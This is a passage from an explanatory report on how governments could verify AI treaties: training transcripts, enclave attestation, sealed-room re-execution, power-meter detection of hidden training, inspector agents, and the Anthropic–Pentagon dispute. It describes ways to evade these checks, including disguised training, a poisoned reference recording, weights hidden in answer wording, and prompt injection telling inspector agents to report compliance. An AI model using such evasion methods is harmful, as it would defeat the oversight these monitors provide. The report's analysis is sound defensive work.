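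Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one is very slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step of a low-compute kind of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, a run of 100 days would take about 270 years to prove on the same hardware, and full training is harder to prove than this kind of fine-tuning. AI chips are designed for quick, approximate arithmetic, while the proofs use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, often very long ones. The proof must also account for every intermediate result.

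Researchers have tried to reduce the computation required by proving less. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only how well a finished model performs on a test. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the questions, and the developer proves the score. Proving the main parts of the computation took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Such a proof could show that a model reached an agreed test score, but not what data it was trained on.

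Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have the developer prove only the pieces of a training run that an auditor picks at random. The developer could also prove that it kept to a policy, for example that its running total of operations stayed below a limit. They estimate that the scheme would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1, and that a working prototype is about three years away. The word "possible" in their title is optimistic, because nobody has yet produced such a proof, in the arithmetic that chips really use, for the half of each training step that turns a language model's errors into changes to its weights. They call this the riskiest part of their plan. Cankaya sensibly prefers re-execution in an isolated data centre and keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a backup.

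### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training reinforces those that score well. The model produces its own training data during the run, so the developer can't commit to the data in advance. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the scheme to this case, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that Choi and colleagues' protocol doesn't cover it either. This gap is serious because developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning to improve their best models.

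Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that the developer commit to the scoring rule and to the random numbers the model uses to choose its words. A verifier can then reproduce each attempt from the weights at that moment. Exact arithmetic matters even more here than in ordinary training, because a rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and with it the rest of the answer. Mathematics and programming are the easiest places to start, because a verifier can recompute the score. If another model does the scoring, that model needs its own transcript. If people do the scoring, the verifier can't rerun their judgement and has to rely on the record.

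Producing the attempts is also ordinary inference, so a developer could do it on chips that supposedly serve customers and then use the results in a training run elsewhere. Verifying this kind of training therefore means checking the inference on those chips too. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes recomputing the chips' outputs to check that they are what the declared model would have produced, which would leave less than 0.01 percent of the capacity for sending out anything else undetected.

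### Fine-tuning after the check

A transcript ends with the last saved copy of the weights. The developer can load that copy the next day and train it on something else at little cost.

An agreement could treat fine-tuning as a new run that needs its own transcript, starting from the fingerprint at the end of the previous transcript. Each declared model would then have an unbroken chain of transcripts back to its random starting weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs for the fine-tuning runs. A proof would fail if the developer used data outside an approved set, exceeded a quota or skipped an update. The proofs cover only methods that train a small part of the model.

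The chain breaks if somebody copies the weights and fine-tunes them in secret on a few chips. Re-execution can't detect this, because inspectors have no record of the secret run to re-execute. They would have to notice that the model in use doesn't match the end of any verified chain, which they can do only on machines they can check.

### Data with an ambiguous purpose

Re-execution can establish which files went into a model, but someone must still judge whether those files were allowed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that both sides agree on a public filter and that the developer prove that the share of data it flags stays below a limit. When the limit is low, the filter's mistakes could make an honest developer appear to break it. This would happen if the limit on weapons data were 1 percent and the filter wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless text. Because the filter is public,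 a dishonest developer could also test its files against it and reword them until they passed.

For much military data, even a perfect filter would not help. Aerial photographs labelled with the type of every vehicle could train a model for traffic planning or for a military drone. As under the general purpose criterion, the type and quantity of data may still be informative, because a traffic planner would have difficulty justifying ten million labelled pictures of tanks.

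### Runs without a transcript

If every check succeeds, the verifier knows that a particular run produced a particular set of weights, but not that it was the only run. Shavit acknowledges that a company could publish valid transcripts and still have trained other models it never disclosed.

Shavit proposed that every chip save a fingerprint of part of its memory at random moments. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce a transcript that accounts for each fingerprint. With ten million chips as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to examine about 6,000 a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of roughly 10²⁶ operations, and about 77,000 a year for a run a tenth that size. The method requires chips that the owner can't tamper with undetected and an inventory that isn't missing any large group of chips. *Verifiable constraints on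 frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* suggests looking instead for a property that inference has and the training of leading models lacks. A data centre could then show that it isn't training such a model, without revealing what it is doing.

An accurate transcript doesn't mean the model is harmless either. Researchers can't reliably predict a model's abilities from its training data and compute. A developer could train a model entirely on permitted text, pass every check, and find afterwards that it is very good at breaking into other countries' computers.

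## Checking which model is running

A training transcript ends with a fingerprint of the finished weights, and two governments could put that fingerprint on a list of approved models. But the owner of a data centre can quickly load different weights, so the verifier also needs evidence that the model answering requests is on the list. The chips can produce signed reports about the software they run, which is enough if both sides trust the chipmaker. If they don't, the verifier can record what goes in and out of the machines and rerun a sample of the work on its own hardware.

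### Chips that report on themselves

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the operating system can't access, so even the computer's administrator can't read the data inside. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a server that combines an Intel processor with Nvidia's AI chips. The Intel processor keeps the customer's software in an enclave, and the Nvidia chips encrypt the links between the components to extend the protection to themselves. Cloud companies already sell this technology, which is called confidential computing.

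Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check what is running in the enclave. Suppose a hospital wants to know which model a cloud company is running before it sends patients' scans. When the server starts, the processor computes a fingerprint, called a measurement, of the software it loads. The hospital sends a random number, and the processor signs the number and the measurement with a secret key. The random number keeps the cloud company from passing off an old report as new. The AI chips sign a separate report. The hospital checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates and compares the measurements with those of approved software. That software can also compute and report a fingerprint of the model's weights. If everything matches, the hospital sends the scans.

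*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of such evidence depends on how well the enclave works, how current the list of approved software is, and how far the user trusts the chip maker. It also depends on other links in the chain of trust.

| Link in the chain | What the verifier has to believe | Whom it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
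| Chip | It isolates the enclave and measures software correctly | The designer, the factory and their governments |
| Signing key | Only a genuine chip holds it | The maker that installed it |
| Certificate | The key belongs to a genuine chip | The maker's certificate service |
| Approved list | The fingerprints are correct and up to date | Whoever compiles the list |
| Measured program | It reports the weights honestly and has no serious flaws | Its authors and reviewers |
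| Building | Nobody has tampered with the hardware | The owner of the data centre |

Some of these parties are the same company. *EnclaveX* (2026), for example, describes a system in which the user checks an Intel processor's signature through a service that Intel runs.

Confidential computing slows models only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a slowdown of less than 7 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. The technique has also become more practical for large models because the Blackwell system protects several connected chips, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the protection in April 2026 as limited to one AI chip at a time. Current versions are usually impractical for models whose weights take up several terabytes, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting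 of more than 100 researchers and engineers that May.

Auditors have begun to use the technology. Baker and colleagues describe a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy tools. Each side could keep some information from the other, but everyone involved had to trust the hardware.

That trust is much harder to justify between rival states. Chip makers designed enclaves mainly to stop attacks by other software on the same machine, and assumed the cloud company would protect the building. Under a treaty, the building's owner is the party under suspicion. Researchers have published attacks that break such protections when the attacker physically possesses the hardware. Better enclosures and seals would help, but inspectors would still have to trust the chip maker. An American inspector checking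 a data centre full of Huawei chips would depend on keys that Huawei installed, and the Chinese government could order the company to sign false reports. Chinese inspectors would have the same worry about Nvidia and the US government.

### The nuclear precedent

Governments have faced this problem with nuclear warheads. An inspector could confirm that a container holds a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement could also reveal the weapon's design. Researchers therefore built information barriers, devices that analyse the measurement internally and show the inspector only a yes or no. The host worries that such a device will leak the measurement, while the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show "yes".

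Cankaya describes two of these devices. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could fully inspect. TRIS used custom hardware for a single task, analysing a compressed radiation spectrum. But Cankaya writes that after three decades of work, researchers have not managed to build mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal custom chips. A review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. Researchers have also shown that someone could sabotage a chip during manufacture in a way that is nearly impossible to detect with an electron microscope.

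The precedent of information barriers is strong evidence against relying on attestation between rivals, because an information barrier performs a far simpler task than an AI server. The barrier runs one fixed analysis, whereas an Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs software that changes every few months. But the precedent doesn't prove that attestation between rivals is impossible. No arms control treaty has yet depended on an information barrier, so governments have never had to decide whether an imperfect one was good enough.

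### Following one request through Cankaya's design

In June 2026, Cankaya proposed a design that lets each side use its own chips and distrust the other's. Nobody has built it. Suppose the United States is the verifier and a user asks a chatbot in a Chinese data centre to summarise a contract.

The request arrives by optical fibre at a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips that can communicate with the outside only over monitored links. A splitter copies the light to a network tap, a small device that the verifier relies on. The tap also receives a copy of the chatbot's outgoing answer. Without interpreting the traffic, it cuts the stream into pieces, computes a fingerprint of each and sends only the fingerprints out of the building. These fingerprints are commitments to the request and the answer.

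The owner receives a copy of everything the tap sends. By computing the same fingerprints from its own record of the traffic, the owner can confirm that the tap is not leaking anything else. The request and the answer stay in the building, where the owner stores them with a manifest listing which fingerprints belong to which job.

Later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random, including the one for the contract summary. It sends its challenge through a one-way link into a sealed room in the data centre. The room has at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. The owner gives each group the stored request and answer, the model's weights, and the technical details needed to repeat the computation.

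Each group checks the files against the fingerprints, runs the request through the model again and compares the result with the recorded answer. It also checks that the model is on the approved list. Judging whether the answer served a permitted purpose is a separate, harder task. The groups then compare verdicts. If they agree, the verdict goes to both governments. If they disagree, no verdict leaves the room and the two sides have to investigate.

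Even a government that trusts its own engineers would struggle to secure a whole AI chip against attack. Cankaya therefore gives each party a very simple trusted computer that sends the heavy computation to an ordinary AI chip. The simple computer passes on the request but withholds the recorded answer. A sabotaged AI chip could return a wrong result, but it couldn't fake a match with the recorded answer without having that answer to copy.

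The only parts both governments have to trust are the ones that route the light. The simplest splitter is two or more glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. It contains no software or circuits that could hide anything. Other optical parts let light through in only one direction, so the verifier can send a challenge into the sealed room without creating a path for secrets to come back. If either side becomes suspicious, it can have a part swapped out and taken to a laboratory.

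A tap could still be rigged to leak secrets through the timing of its signals. To prevent this, the owner's equipment receives the fingerprints and forwards them in batches or at random times. The owner could then alter them, so another splitter returns a copy of the forwarded fingerprints to the tap, which can check that they are unchanged. Each side can thus check the other's equipment without needing to understand how it works inside.

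Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent, and to take weeks or months to install. These are goals, not estimates from a working system. Ordinary network taps are already sold commercially, and the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to copy and record trading traffic in Frankfurt. But nobody has built the tamper-resistant version the proposal needs, with the filtering fixed in its circuits, or shown that rival governments could install and power it safely. Guards would also have to watch the site for hidden radio signals and messages sent through the power lines. Training is harder to monitor this way than inference, because the chips exchange so much data with each other during training.

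Cankaya gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 chips answering 17 billion requests a day. By the sampling formula for training records, 3,000 checks that found no violations would give 95 percent confidence that no more than 0.1 percent of the requests broke the rules. That is a good result for so few checks, but it would still allow up to 17 million forbidden requests a day.

### Re-executing a model's answers

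The sealed room is useful only if an honest re-run gives the same answer. Models generate each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random, and rounding errors add variation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a large model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even with the random choice switched off.

Karvonen and colleagues removed most of the variation by having both sides start from the same random seed. The verifier feeds the finished answer into its own copy of the model and checks whether that copy would have chosen the same tokens. The copy can process the whole answer at once, which is often three to five times faster than writing it. In honest re-runs, more than 98 percent of the tokens matched exactly.

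The researchers tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. To imitate a company cutting costs, they rounded the weights to four bits, which makes a model cheaper to run but usually a little worse. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the method detected this almost perfectly from 300 tokens, at no extra cost to the company. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the researchers pooled results from different types of chip, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness of the largest model's answers. They also did not test the method on a secretly fine-tuned copy of the approved model, which is probably what a treaty inspector would worry about most.

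Someone who controls a server could use the remaining variation to smuggle out a model's weights, or the results of undeclared work, hidden in subtle changes to the wording of ordinary answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) re-executed answers on a separate server to limit this. For a model with 30 billion weights, they reduced the room for hidden information to less than 0.5 percent. By their estimate, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1 percent in one place and 0.01 percent in another. The discrepancy matters for planning inspections, because checking a million honest items would produce 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and 100 at the second.

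If a verifier could reproduce a model's outputs exactly, the owner could not dismiss a mismatch as rounding error. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that common inference software already gives bit-for-bit identical results if the verifier knows enough about the original run. The verifier needs to know the type of chip, the software versions, the exact weights, how the owner split the model among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last of these normally changes while the model is running, and recording it takes one extra number per forward pass. Exact reproduction failed only for a few compressed models whose software adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

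Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor. It predicted every bit of a full forward pass through a model with 4 billion weights. A government could use such a program to check work done on a rival's AI chips without owning or trusting any of them. The program is a proof of concept, however, and Cankaya has not optimised it for speed.

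All three projects are prototypes. The researchers have released their code, and anyone can already use *DiFR* to check whether a cloud company is running the open model it advertises. Researchers still need to make replay work for much larger models and on machines whose owner is trying to defeat it, which is mostly an engineering problem. This part of the design is considerably further along than the tamper-resistant taps.

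### Telling training from inference

Re-execution can show that recorded answers came from the approved model, but not that the chips did nothing else. An owner could serve customers for most of each minute and train a second model in the rest. Network traffic might expose this, because chips training a model repeatedly compute and then exchange their results, while chips answering separate batches of questions exchange little data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for this difference, but warns that newer ways of spreading training across sites may make the method ineffective.

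Most recent experiments have used power instead. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine readings already available from Nvidia chips, such as temperature and power use, once a second across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The method adds almost no overhead, but it depends on the owner being unable to falsify the readings, so between rivals it has the same weakness as attestation.

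An external probe avoids that assumption. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 to record 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, then tested whether software could classify models it had not seen before. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe but gave the software examples only of permitted work and had it flag anything different. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on the power supply of an entire site, which would be much easier to install than a probe on every chip.

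| Experiment | Ordinary training | Hidden or disguised training | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, chip readings | 98% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy in the hardest cases | 3% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, probe on one chip | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule | Part of the 3% of errors |
| Kimpson, probe on one chip | At least 99.9% of five-second samples detected | All 188 hidden episodes detected, usually within about three seconds | One in 8.8 hours |
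| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated site | At least 96% detected | As few as 27% of five-minute samples, but at least 87% of runs over a day | 1% per sample; 0.1% per run over a day |

Kimpson's result, which looks the best, comes from a chip that was idle for almost all of those 8.8 hours. The chip spent less than half an hour answering requests. There were no false alarms in that time, but it is too short to rule out a rate of several an hour, which would soon overwhelm inspectors responsible for thousands of chips. The experiment also used only one chip and a tiny model with 168 million weights.

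The other weakness is the reference recording. The software learns what permitted work looks like from the owner's chips, so an owner who secretly trains during the recording can cause it to accept training as permitted. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the software stopped detecting one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson compares this to warhead inspection, where an inspector who uses a real warhead as a template first has to establish that the template is real. Inspectors would need to watch the reference recording being made and later test the alarm by running their own training.

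Disguising training also makes it less efficient. The four disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In the simulated data centre, the most effective disguise would require 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model, according to small-scale tests. A power meter could therefore make hidden training slower and more expensive even without detecting it. But an alarm would not prove that anyone had trained a model, because other work whose power use has a similar rhythm can also trigger the site meter.

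Power readings are much worse at measuring how much computing took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much energy Nvidia's A100 chips use for different kinds of calculation. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use numbers with fewer bits, which the chip processes faster. When the verifier could also re-execute the declared work and impose other restrictions, the upper bound on hidden work fell to 5.9 percent. Power meters are therefore most useful as a supplement to re-execution.

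### Customers, allies and rivals

Attestation suits customers because they already rely on the chip maker. A hospital that rents Nvidia chips, for example, mainly wants protection from careless staff, hackers and a cloud company that might swap in a cheaper model. The technology is available now and adds little overhead, at least for models that fit on the supported systems. Customers who use open models can also check a few answers by regenerating them with the method in *DiFR*, which requires nothing from the chip maker.

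Attestation could also work between close allies, especially if they buy the same chips and already share secrets. They should still agree on who maintains the list of approved software, and let each other's inspectors look for tampering. An ally might have commercial reasons to cheat, but it would risk a valuable relationship and would probably need the chip maker's help to forge an attestation.

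Rivals need something closer to Cankaya's design. They could still switch attestation on, because a cheat would then have one more thing to forge, but neither side should treat a signed report as proof. No government can currently prove to a hostile one which models a large data centre is running. Judging by the prototypes, this could change within a few years if governments paid for the taps and the sealed room and then invited skilled attackers to try to defeat them, though even a perfect system would cover only the machines behind the taps.

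## Checking what a model is used for

A verifier may be able to confirm that an approved model produced a recorded answer, but an approved model can also do forbidden work. A hospital and an army can load the same weights and will sometimes send the same request. Whether the use is civilian or military depends on what people do with the answer, usually after it has left the data centre. An inspector therefore has to infer the purpose, and much of the evidence is outside the computer.

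### Depots or targets

Suppose a country has promised not to use its civilian chips for choosing targets. One of its data centres runs an approved model that ranks delivery routes. A request arrives with 12 pairs of coordinates, a priority for each and a maximum range of 300 kilometres. The model returns the route that reaches the most important places over the shortest distance. The same route could help a wholesaler restock its depots or an air force plan drone strikes on enemy depots.

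| Evidence | Suggests deliveries | Suggests targeting | How a cheat could disguise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's identity | The approved route model | The same model | No disguise needed |
| Prompt | Places in the customer's own country that recur every week | Places across a border that appear once | Alter the coordinates |
| Tools the model calls | Road maps, traffic reports, opening hours | Satellite pictures, maps of air defences | Run those tools on another computer |
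| Customer | A firm with lorries, drivers and tax records | A defence ministry, or a firm founded last month | Send requests through a real wholesaler |
| Network | The firm's offices | A military network | Relay the traffic through an office |
| What happens next | Goods arrive and somebody pays for them | Something explodes | Very difficult, except by waiting |

The prompt is easy to disguise. An air force can add 40 degrees to every longitude, which moves its targets from a neighbouring country to a harmless one but keeps all the straight-line distances the same. The model then gives the same ranking, and the air force subtracts the 40 degrees. This works for drones, which can fly straight, but not if the model has to look up roads. A record of the model's tool calls is therefore useful even when the prompt looks innocent. If a lorry firm's model never looks up roads, the firm should be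 asked to explain why.

An inspector can combine the evidence with Bayes' rule:

odds after = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃ …

A likelihood ratio measures how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if the request is for targeting than if it is for deliveries. As an example with invented numbers, suppose one routing request in 10,000 is for targeting. The model's identity has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds. Coordinates across a border have a ratio of 20, the absence of road searches 10, and a customer without lorries 10. Together they multiply the odds by 2,000, which raises the chance of targeting to about one in six. That justifies asking the customer a question but not accusing a government. If bombs later fell on the same coordinates, with a ratio of 1,000, the chance would rise above 99 percent.

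Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent, and they often aren't. For example, a charity that flies medicine into a war zone by drone would send coordinates across a border, never ask about roads and own no lorries, so all three signs would have the same innocent explanation.

### Lists of banned uses and automated screening

Governments would first have to agree on which uses to ban. Besides fraud and covert influence campaigns, Cankaya's blacklist might include helping unapproved users with chemical, biological or nuclear work. Such a list needs definitions that someone can apply to a record. "Choosing targets", for example, could mean giving the order to fire, ranking sites that an officer has already picked, or pointing out unusual buildings in a satellite photograph.

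A program in the data centre's sealed room could then screen a sample of the stored requests and answers. Deciding whether an answer is evidence of a banned use takes judgement. Internet companies have used automated content moderation for decades, but Cankaya warns that keyword matching and simple pattern recognition can fail when someone is trying to evade them. Cankaya proposes using "inspector agents", which are language models that read the records and give a verdict.

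Early versions of this exist. Hausenloy and Li, whose work Cankaya describes, used Anthropic's model Claude to build an inspector that returns a verdict, its confidence and the signals it relied on. In their demonstration, the inspector used readings such as power and temperature to distinguish training from inference and estimate the size of models, but it did not try to judge what a model was being used for. Anthropic's tool Clio comes closer to doing that. It analyses what customers ask Claude about and gives the company's staff only high-level summaries. According to Cankaya, it catches coordinated misuse, but Anthropic deliberately doesn't connect its results to automatic enforcement. Another system, Agentic Witnessing, lets a language model read private files but return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

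Unlike a chemist's instruments, these inspectors may follow instructions that a user writes into a request, such as an instruction to report that everything is in order. Researchers call this prompt injection, and Cankaya lists resistance to it as an open problem. But because the owner must keep the records, inspectors can screen them again years later with better software, so a cheat has to fool future programs as well as current ones.

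### How errors affect the results

Earlier calculations about sampling assumed that a check always recognises a violation. A program that judges use will miss some violations and flag some innocent requests. If a share *f* of requests breaks the rules and the program recognises a share *s* of those it sees, the chance that *n* random checks catch at least one is

1 − (1 − *s* × *f*)ⁿ

The table applies this to a random sample of 6,000 requests. If one request in 1,000 is forbidden, the sample contains about six forbidden requests. The error rates are assumptions.

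| Violations recognised | Innocent requests flagged | Chance of catching at least one violation | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 99.5% | 60 | 8% |
| 50% | 1% | 95% | 60 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 95% | 6 | 33% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 26% | 6 | 5% |

Even the program in the first row would produce about eleven false alarms for every real one. A human could review 65 alarms fairly quickly, but the owner would have to let someone read dozens of innocent customers' requests. The last row might describe a program that works well on ordinary users but faces a government that has studied it. Inspectors could learn little about that case from an error rate measured on a company's usual customers, because few customers test hundreds of wordings to find one that passes. Cankaya treats how robust inspector agents are against such opponents as an open research question,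 and asks whether the agents will benefit from the same AI progress that makes the monitored models more capable.

Random sampling also works badly when a few requests are enough to do harm. The fleet in Cankaya's example answers 17 billion requests a day. If an army used it to rank 1,000 targets a day, with one request for each, 6,000 random checks a day would have a 0.035 percent chance of drawing any of those requests. Over a year, the chance would be only about 12 percent, even if the program detected every violation in the sample.

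Inspectors would do much better by narrowing the search. Suppose a simple filter picked out one million requests that ranked places without looking up any roads, and the army's 1,000 were among them. Six thousand random checks within that group would almost certainly find at least one. The army would try to stay out of the group, for instance by having the model look up unneeded roads. That would take little effort, so inspectors would need several filters and would have to keep some of them secret.

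### Customers and visits

Customer checks are harder to fool with clever wording. Besides checking who owns its large customers, a data centre could ask what they do and why they need the model, then compare the answers with company registers and tax records. It could also report customers whose use doesn't fit their business. These checks can catch a front company with no staff, but they are much less likely to catch a real wholesaler that passes on requests for the army.

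An agreement could let inspectors visit the wholesaler, much as they would visit the ink plant. They would look for lorries, drivers and depots, and ask for the delivery notes from a few days they chose. Under managed access, the firm could cover its prices and its customers' names. But a route model might have thousands of business customers, many of them in countries that hadn't signed the agreement.

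Inspectors would learn the most from visiting a military headquarters, but that is also where they are least likely to be let in. Without that visit, the best evidence might come only after an attack, too late to help the victims. The attacked country would then know where the bombs fell, and a program in the sealed room could search past requests for those coordinates, or for the same pattern of distances between them in case someone had shifted them. A match could also be a coincidence, because a wholesaler might have used the model to plan deliveries to a factory that was later bombed.

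### Anthropic, the Pentagon and Minab

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that the company supplying a model may not know what it is used for, so governments may not be able to find out by asking the supplier. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had versions made for national security work. Anthropic allowed these agencies to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

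The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these terms as a purely contractual limit. Anthropic cannot enforce them technically or see the Pentagon's prompts. A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivery.

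The dispute began when the Pentagon asked for a contract that would permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two of them. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until 27 February 2026 to accept. It refused, and that day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", under a law that Congress wrote to address sabotage by adversaries.

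The government said that Anthropic wanted a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under-secretary responsible for research, warned in a memorandum that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. In court, the government backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a hidden way into deployed models and argued instead that it could not trust the company to ensure their integrity. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later said that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", in a post that MeriTalk quotes.

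Courts have since disagreed about the label, which the Pentagon imposed under two different laws. In August the California court ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree. For now, contractors may not use Claude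 in their work for the Pentagon but may use it in other work.

The day after Trump's order, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. In the first hours, American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 100 children, according to AP's reconstruction (2026). American forces were choosing targets with the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes how officers plan strikes in Maven by clicking and dragging, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

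Published accounts differ on what Maven used Claude for. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but helped to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If the United States had promised not to use Claude to choose targets, it might be able to claim compliance under the first account, but the use described in the second would plainly violate the promise.

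Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the Minab strike, but that the use did not break Anthropic's rules because a human makes the final decision (The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026)). The two statements are compatible because the rule concerns what people do with Claude's output. But Anthropic could not check what people did with it either. The output would be the same whether an officer studied it for an hour or approved it in five seconds, so Amodei had to rely on the military's account of its own procedures.

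The military may not have known either. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that in March a spokesperson told journalists investigating a different strike that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular air strikes. If that is true, even inspectors with full access might have found no record linking the model's output to a strike.

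Semafor's sources blamed the school strike on people working with old information, not on AI. The Decoder reports that an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the official target database. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg later learned of an unreleased Pentagon review that attributed the strike to old satellite pictures, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Both explanations can be true, because officers who trust a fast system may not check how old its data is.

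Engineers could fix part of this problem by having Maven record each call to Claude, the answer, the officer who approved it and the order that followed, and by fingerprinting the records so that nobody could change them unnoticed. The political obstacle is much larger, because a government that would not accept two restrictions from its own supplier is unlikely to let a rival's software read its soldiers' prompts.

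### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own chips, so there may be no supplier that keeps customer records or monitors use. The developer can forbid military use in the licence but may never find out who has ignored the ban. It cannot withdraw the copies, and users can train them further to answer requests they would otherwise refuse.

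Published weights make part of verification easier because the verifier can download the same model and reproduce a recorded answer without asking the owner to reveal secret weights. The verifier can also study in advance what the model can do. These advantages apply only at data centres where the verifier can get the records, and an army doesn't need to use such a data centre.

The computing involved may be tiny. Suppose each of the 1,000 targeting requests takes 2,000 tokens and the army uses a model with 30 billion weights. A model needs roughly two operations per weight for each token, so the day's work comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. At the speed assumed earlier, one H100 could finish it in five minutes. In practice it might take several times as long, but no chip inventory will be accurate enough to rule out a single hidden chip. To detect small military uses of a published model,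 an inspectorate would have to rely on informants, captured equipment and evidence from the battlefield.

### What could count as quantity

Chemical inspectors infer purpose from type, quantity and context. AI has fairly good equivalents for type, such as the model and the tools it calls, and for context, such as the customer and its network, but an equivalent for quantity is harder to find.

Computing time would reveal some banned uses. If a government wanted the same model to read 1,000 tokens of private messages a day from each of 100 million people, it would need about 170 H100s running around the clock, or 50,000 times as much computing as the targeting requests. A customer that claimed to run a chain of shoe shops would have trouble explaining why it needed that much. Bans on mass surveillance and large influence campaigns are therefore easier to verify than bans on targeting, at least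 when the work runs on rented chips.

For smaller uses, inspectors could count the customer's own activity, such as deliveries. If a wholesaler has 40 lorries and each makes 15 stops a day, it should need to rank about 600 places a day and should have about 600 delivery notes. Most of the places should also appear again within a few weeks, because shops need restocking. Places ranked as bombing targets would be less likely to reappear. If the wholesaler ranks 700 places a day but can document only 600 deliveries, inspectors can ask about the other 100.

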